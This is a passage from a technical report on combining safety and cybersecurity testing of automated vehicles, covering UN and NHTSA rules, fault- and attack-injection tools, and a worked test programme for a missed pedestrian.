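| Impersonation in messages the vehicle receives, including messages between vehicles and satellite positioning signals | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Interference with sensors or short-range wireless systems | Apply security controls to systems that have remote access |
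| Physical manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Tampering that circumvents monitoring systems | Control access to data and code, and possibly compare data from different sources |

Most of these mitigations suit computer networks better than perception. A vehicle can check the signature on another car's message, but civilian GPS signals have no signature. Access controls can stop an intruder from changing a lidar's software, but they don't stop someone from shining a laser into its receiver. The regulation's example of sensor manipulation is holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, which is very different from adding a false pedestrian to a point cloud.

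Comparing data from different sources is the most useful of the listed measures for perception, and it can reveal an accidentally misaligned lidar as well as a spoofed one. But the list places it under threats such as falsified driving data, not under interference with sensors.

UNECE's *UN R155* (2023) records an amendment meant to make the list clearer by improving its explanations and examples of spoofing threats. Of the 58 parties that applied the regulation, 35 were present, and all of them voted for the amendment.

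If a mitigation listed in UNECE's regulation is irrelevant or insufficient for a risk, manufacturers must use another appropriate one. They must also test their security measures before approval. But the regulation sets no pass mark for lidar spoofing, such as a minimum share of pedestrians that a vehicle must detect under attack. The approval authority tests only a selection of measures, so a vehicle could presumably gain approval without the authority testing it against lidar spoofing.

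NHTSA's guidance is more specific about perception than the UN list. It includes GPS spoofing, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and attempts to make machine-learning systems detect things that aren't there. The UN list has no entry for altered road signs, though manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that aren't on it. NHTSA only recommends that manufacturers "consider" the risks it names, which is a weaker obligation than the UN's.

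Both documents also combine safety and security in places. NHTSA recommends a single development process that aims to remove unreasonable safety risks, including those from cyber threats. It wants vehicles to respond safely "even when an attack is successful", which is close to what safety engineers want after a component fails.

UNECE's regulation requires approval authorities to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives all three ISO standards as examples of that knowledge. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, without mentioning intent. Its list of threats includes software bugs, administrative errors and accidental data loss, mostly because they can expose information or give an attacker an opportunity.

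The regulation also requires vehicles to log data that help detect attacks and analyse them afterwards. Engineers checking whether an accidental defect caused a vehicle to miss a pedestrian would need many of the same records. But a log that covers only network traffic and software changes may contain no trace of a laser shone through the lidar's front window.

### The new rules on automated driving

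The UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. The two regulations are a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185 (UNECE, 2026), which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

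The rules take effect in late July 2026 according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but in January 2027 according to The Straits Times, so it is unclear whether they were in force in December 2026.

The proposed technical regulation, summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task. Monitoring and reporting would continue after the vehicle enters service. According to UNECE, a leader of the drafting group told a meeting in March 2026 that both drafts relied more on these elements than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria.

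An approach without fixed tests leaves room for evidence about both attacks and accidents. A fixed test, such as braking for a dummy in clear weather, would cover one situation. In a safety case, a manufacturer could argue that the vehicle stays safe whenever it loses its lidar for two seconds, and support this with tests that apply whether a loose cable or a jammer caused the loss. But the manufacturer could also submit separate evidence for attacks and accidents without relating the two.

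The drafting process kept some of the old division. In April 2026, a UNECE group on cybersecurity and software updates, separate from the main drafting group, examined the cyber and software requirements in the technical regulation on automated driving, according to UNECE (2026). That is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it doesn't show whether a manufacturer has to test an attack combined with an ordinary fault.

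The ISO standards may change as well. ISO lists both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as due for revision, and ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) is under review. Work on a new draft of ISO 21448 began in July 2026, but its stated scope still excludes cybersecurity threats. Unless that changes before publication, a failure to detect a pedestrian will still fall under different standards depending on whether low sun or a laser caused it.

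## Can one test programme cover both?

One programme can cover part of the work. A planner that doesn't know about a pedestrian responds in the same way whether dirt or a laser hid the pedestrian, so engineers need to test that response only once. How often dirt hides a pedestrian and how easily a laser can do it are separate questions. For a cause $c$, the probability of a crash is

$$P(\text{crash}\mid c)=\sum_e P(e\mid c)\,P(\text{crash}\mid e),$$

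where $e$ is a particular error in the perception output, including how long it lasts and what the traffic is doing at the time. Tests of the planner estimate $P(\text{crash}\mid e)$, which applies to every cause. Engineers have to measure $P(e\mid c)$ separately for each cause. The formula also assumes that the cause affects the crash only through the perception output, so it doesn't fit an attacker who hides a pedestrian and tampers with the brakes as well.

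### Three places to inject an error

Testers can make a car miss a pedestrian by disturbing the physical signal, for instance by shining a light into a real lidar or spraying mud on its window. They can also alter the sensor data by removing the pedestrian's points from a scan before it reaches the detector, or they can delete the pedestrian from the perception output.

| Where testers inject the error | What is realistic | Cost of repeating a test | Defences the test exercises |
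|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signal | The response of the sensor and everything after it | High | The sensor's own protection, such as pulse coding, and all later defences |
| Sensor data | The response of the perception software, if the altered data resemble the real thing | Moderate | Detection, sensor fusion and software checks on the data |
| Perception output | The response of the planner, if the chosen error can really occur | Low | The planner and any checks on the object list |

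Output injection skips the sensors, so it needs few resources and works for any combination of them. But a lidar with pulse coding would get the same result as one without. Nascimento and colleagues explicitly exclude sensor noise, sensor failures and failures inside neural networks, and they present output injection as a complement to tests that cover these.

Output injection can also make an attack detector look better than it is. Suppose the detector compares the object list with the raw lidar scan. In the test, only the list is wrong and the scan still shows the pedestrian, so the detector easily catches the mismatch. A real laser attack would remove the pedestrian from the scan too, so the scan and the list would match.

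Altering the sensor data avoids this problem, but the alterations must be accurate. To simulate rain on a camera, Tian and colleagues draw tilted streaks across the image and mix the brightness beneath them with random noise. Only a test with a wet camera can show whether a detector responds to these streaks as it does to real rain. VALU3S's *Model-Implemented Attack Injection*, a guide from a European project on testing automated systems, likewise warns that a simulated attack may not accurately match the real one, and that later design changes can make early results less useful.

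Physical tests show whether an error can happen in the sensor under test. They need hardware, a closed track and enough time to repeat each run in similar light and weather. It therefore makes sense to use output injection to find out which errors are dangerous, and to save physical tests for checking whether those errors can happen.

### Tools for both faults and attacks

Several research tools can inject both faults and attacks, though their published experiments often cover only one of the two. ComFASE, for example, interferes with radio messages between simulated vehicles. In *ComFASE*, Malik, Maleki and colleagues (2022) used it on a platoon of four cars that set their speed from one another's messages. While the platoon sped up and slowed down in a regular wave, the researchers delayed all messages to and from the second car by 0.2 to 3 seconds. They kept this up for 1 to 30 seconds,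 starting at one of 25 points in the wave.

Of the 11,250 combinations, 5,923 (53 per cent) ended in a collision. In another 25 runs, the researchers blocked the second car's messages until the end of the simulation, and all of them ended in a collision. Delays were most dangerous when they began while the lead car was accelerating hard, because the cars behind kept acting on that acceleration after the leader had started to brake. In about a third of the collisions caused by delays, the car that ran into another was the third or fourth in line, even though the attack targeted the second.

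Malik and colleagues injected only attacks, although they describe ComFASE as a tool for both attacks and faults. VALU3S lists five models in its library, all of them attacks: delay, denial of service, two kinds of jamming and destructive interference. But the tool creates delay by changing the simulated travel time of the radio signal, so an accidentally overloaded channel that delayed the same messages by the same amount would cause the same collisions. The runs don't show how often channels get overloaded or how easily someone could jam them. The simulated cars also had no sensors to measure the gap ahead and no security checks, so the collision rate is a poor guide to real platoons.

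The 11,250 runs took about seven hours on one computer, or roughly two seconds each. At that speed, testers can try thousands of start times and durations instead of guessing which ones matter.

In *On the Evaluation of Three Pre-Injection Analysis Techniques*, Folkesson, Sangchoolie and colleagues (2022) treat an attack as a special kind of fault, following the taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues. Their tool, MODIFI, injects both faults and attacks into models of vehicle software. It can flip a bit or hold a value constant, as a hardware fault might, or simulate jamming and replayed messages.

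In a model of an electronic braking system, researchers inverted every bit of a single signal for one time step at a chosen moment during braking. They repeated this at each of 691 places in the model. The change corrupted the model's output in 525 cases (76 per cent), and in 65 of them the estimated speed was wrong by more than 10 km/h. The simulation detected none of the 525 errors, but the braking model had no error detection of its own, so the result doesn't show that such attacks are hard to detect. The researchers call the inversion an attack, but a defect that inverted the same bits would have the same effect.

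Their main result saves time in tests of either kind. If an error in one place can reach the output only through another, one test can cover both. Skipping such duplicates cut the braking tests from 691 to 486, with identical results. Across eleven vehicle models, the saving was 30 to 43 per cent.

CarFASE, a later tool from members of the same group, injects faults and attacks into driving software in the CARLA simulator. Its published demonstration injected only faults. It changed the brightness of the camera images OpenPilot received in a braking scenario and added salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels).

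An earlier CARLA tool, *AVFI* (2019), deals only with faults. A tester selects a location, such as particular neurons in the driving network, and the tool can flip bits there or hold them at one value. It measures the effect by counting traffic violations per kilometre, including leaving the lane, driving on the kerb and hitting something.

### Faults and attacks on the same driving software

The noise that CarFASE treats as a fault appears as an attack in *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025). That study replaced 80 per cent of the pixels in a camera image with black or white, and notes that electromagnetic interference or hardware tampering could cause such noise. A detector trained only on normal data identified attacks with more than 95 per cent accuracy and fewer than 5 per cent false positives. But the study tested no accidental faults, so the detector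 might also flag a broken camera as an attack.

The study covered seven attacks in more than 160 simulated runs, but some of the attacks could hardly have affected the driving. One added phantom objects to the lidar data, but the driving software didn't use the lidar. Another limited the sensors to 20 updates a second, although they produced only ten. Labelling an alteration an attack therefore doesn't show that it tests the vehicle as severely as a real attacker would.

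*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) comes closer to a direct comparison. It injected adversarial attacks and software faults into the same trained driving agent, and found that both could cause wrong decisions and seriously endanger safety. One simulator can therefore run both kinds of test. Deciding which is more dangerous is harder because the answer depends on how strong the researchers make each disturbance. They could match a fault and an attack by the number of pixels changed or by how long a pedestrian stays hidden, and the two methods might give opposite rankings. For scratches on camera lenses, He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by drawing the random scratches from the same range of shapes as the designed ones.

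Controlled comparisons on complete vehicle software were still hard to find in 2025 and 2026. Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, presents a combined safety and cybersecurity method for testing driving algorithms, along with a tool that varies the traffic scenario in one stage and the sensor data in another. LISHA, a Brazilian laboratory, has a broader plan for July to September 2026, called *SDAV Fault Injection*. It plans to test one prototype vehicle with physical faults, sensor errors, timing problems and cyberattacks, then repeat the same disturbances in simulation. If the laboratory reports the two sets of results side by side, they would show how well simulation predicts the effects of each kind of disturbance.

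Fault-injection software can support an attack study if testers restrict what it injects. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) used such software to attack OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. In a real car, an interface called Panda enforces safety limits on OpenPilot, but the simulator bypasses it. The researchers kept their false values within Panda's limits so that the attacks could also evade its checks in a real car. Without that restriction, the simulated attacks might have succeeded only because Panda's checks were missing.

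Engineers can also test ordinary safety features against attacks. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly evaluated features such as automatic emergency braking in isolation. It examines how these features affect OpenPilot's resistance to adversarial patches when the whole system is running. Emergency braking can prevent a collision even if the patch goes undetected, provided that the patch doesn't also cause false readings from the sensors used for braking.

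### A programme for a missed pedestrian

Suppose a company wants to know whether its car will hit a pedestrian its software fails to detect. All the numbers below are invented. The car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) when a pedestrian comes into view, standing in the road 45 metres ahead.

The engineers start in simulation by deleting the pedestrian from the perception output for longer and longer periods until the car no longer stops in time. A simple calculation shows roughly where that limit should be. If the miss begins as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, the longest the car can tolerate is

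$$\tau=\frac{D-v^2/(2a)}{v}-r,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is its deceleration and $r$ is its reaction time once it detects the pedestrian. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the car can tolerate a miss of 1.5 seconds. At 72 km/h, the limit falls to about 0.4 seconds. The simulation can also cover cases that the formula leaves out, such as a pedestrian who flickers in and out of the list. The resulting limits apply to accidents and attacks alike.

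Next, the engineers measure how often accidental misses last that long. They need recordings in which people or independent sensors have marked every pedestrian, because the car's own records omit anyone it didn't detect. Suppose the software misses the pedestrian for at least 1.5 seconds in four of 20,000 comparable encounters. The estimated rate is 1 in 5,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000. Ordinary recordings may contain few broken sensors, so the engineers also have to inject hardware faults and combine the results with failure rates from bench tests.

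A security team also needs a threat model, because these recordings don't show what an attacker could do. It might describe an attacker at the roadside who knows which lidar the car uses but has never had access to the car. From the simulation, the team already knows that the attack must hide the pedestrian for 1.5 seconds, while the car travels from 45 to 22.5 metres away. Hiding the pedestrian in 90 per cent of frames may not be enough if the software recovers in the remaining frames.

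Suppose the team tries this on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian and succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. The attack's success rate is about 30 per cent under those conditions. Adding this to the accident rate of 1 in 5,000 would be meaningless, because the 30 per cent applies only when someone attacks. If all 40 attempts failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate would be about 7 per cent, but that limit would apply only to the same attack carried out in the same way.

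The last stage tests whether the car detects the problem and responds safely. Engineers feed the complete perception software sensor data recorded during accidental misses and attacks, along with plenty of normal data to measure false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects within half a second that part of the lidar scan is missing, and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car travels 7.5 metres before braking and about 28 metres while braking. It stops about 9 metres short of the pedestrian without having detected them, whether mud or a laser caused the gap.

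The engineers can use recordings to test how quickly the monitor raises an alarm, but they need a simulator or a track to test the whole stop. Once the car brakes, its position no longer matches the recording, so the later scans show the pedestrian from the wrong distance. The security team should also attack again after learning how the monitor works, since they may find a way to hide the pedestrian without leaving a suspicious gap.

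| Result | Valid for accidents? | Valid for attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| The longest miss the planner tolerates | Yes | Yes |
| How often long misses occur in ordinary driving | Yes | No |
| How often an attempted attack causes a long miss | No | Yes, for that attack and threat model |
| Whether the monitor notices the lost data | Yes, for the faults tested | Yes, for the attacks tested |
| Whether the car stops safely after an alarm | Yes | Yes, if the attacker doesn't interfere with the response |
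| Whether the software can tell an attack from a fault | Only if the tests include both | Only if the tests include both |

If the company changes the planner, it must repeat the first stage, and the planner's new limit may change what counts as a dangerous miss in later stages. A new lidar doesn't affect the planner's tolerance, but the company must measure accidental misses and attack success again.

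### Planning the tests together

The example started from an error the engineers already had in mind. To find such errors systematically, they can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls the vehicle, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation, such as failing to brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path. They then work out what could lead to each unsafe action.

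STPA-Sec extends the method to security by including deliberate causes. For the missed pedestrian, the analysis could list low sun, a dead receiver and a laser under the same unsafe action. The team would then see that one emergency response might cover all three, while pulse coding would help only against the laser. The analysis doesn't show how likely each cause is or whether the laser attack is feasible, so it can guide testing but not replace it.

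*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* used STPA, without its security extension, to plan fault-injection tests of OpenPilot. The tests triggered each fault under conditions chosen to cover more unsafe situations. An attacker could look for the same conditions, so a security team could reuse the list of conditions even though the study was about faults in sensor data.

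Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, argues that companies that analyse safety and security separately may overlook dependencies between them. Companies can record those dependencies in an attack-fault tree, which Pekaric, Raschke and colleagues (2026) describe as a combination of attack trees and fault trees. The unwanted event is at the top, and the branches below it show which faults and attacks could cause it, alone or together. If the event is a car leaving its lane, one branch could require both false satellite signals and poor lidar matching, the combination that FusionRipper exploited. Separate attack and fault trees could leave that branch out. But multiplying a measured fault rate by a guessed attack rate would make the tree's result look more precise than it is.

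Combining tests can also make it unclear who must fix a problem. If a report states only that the car missed a pedestrian for two seconds, the lidar and detector teams may blame each other's components, and both may expect the planner to compensate. A joint report needs to record cause and effect separately. It could use Bulusu's labels for origin, layer and effect, but the company would still have to name the team responsible for each fix.

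*Analysis of the Interplay between dependability and security attributes* (Sangchoolie, 2023) treats an attack as equivalent to a fault, and the intrusion it causes as equivalent to an error. Prevention aims to stop an attack from becoming an intrusion, while detection and handling deal with an intrusion that has already happened. If handling works, the system continues with reduced functions or shuts down safely, much as it would after a component failure. Security engineers could therefore take charge of prevention and share the design of the emergency response with safety engineers.

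More seriously, managers may mistake a good result under random faults for evidence of security. Experiments with guided fault injection have shown that random tests can miss many dangerous moments, and an attacker needs only one. Engineers could also spend months on a problem that no real attacker can cause, for example if the only dangerous errors require a laser to hit a moving lidar perfectly from a kilometre away.

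For each of the worst errors that testers find by searching, a joint report should state whether anyone has produced it on a real sensor and under what threat model.
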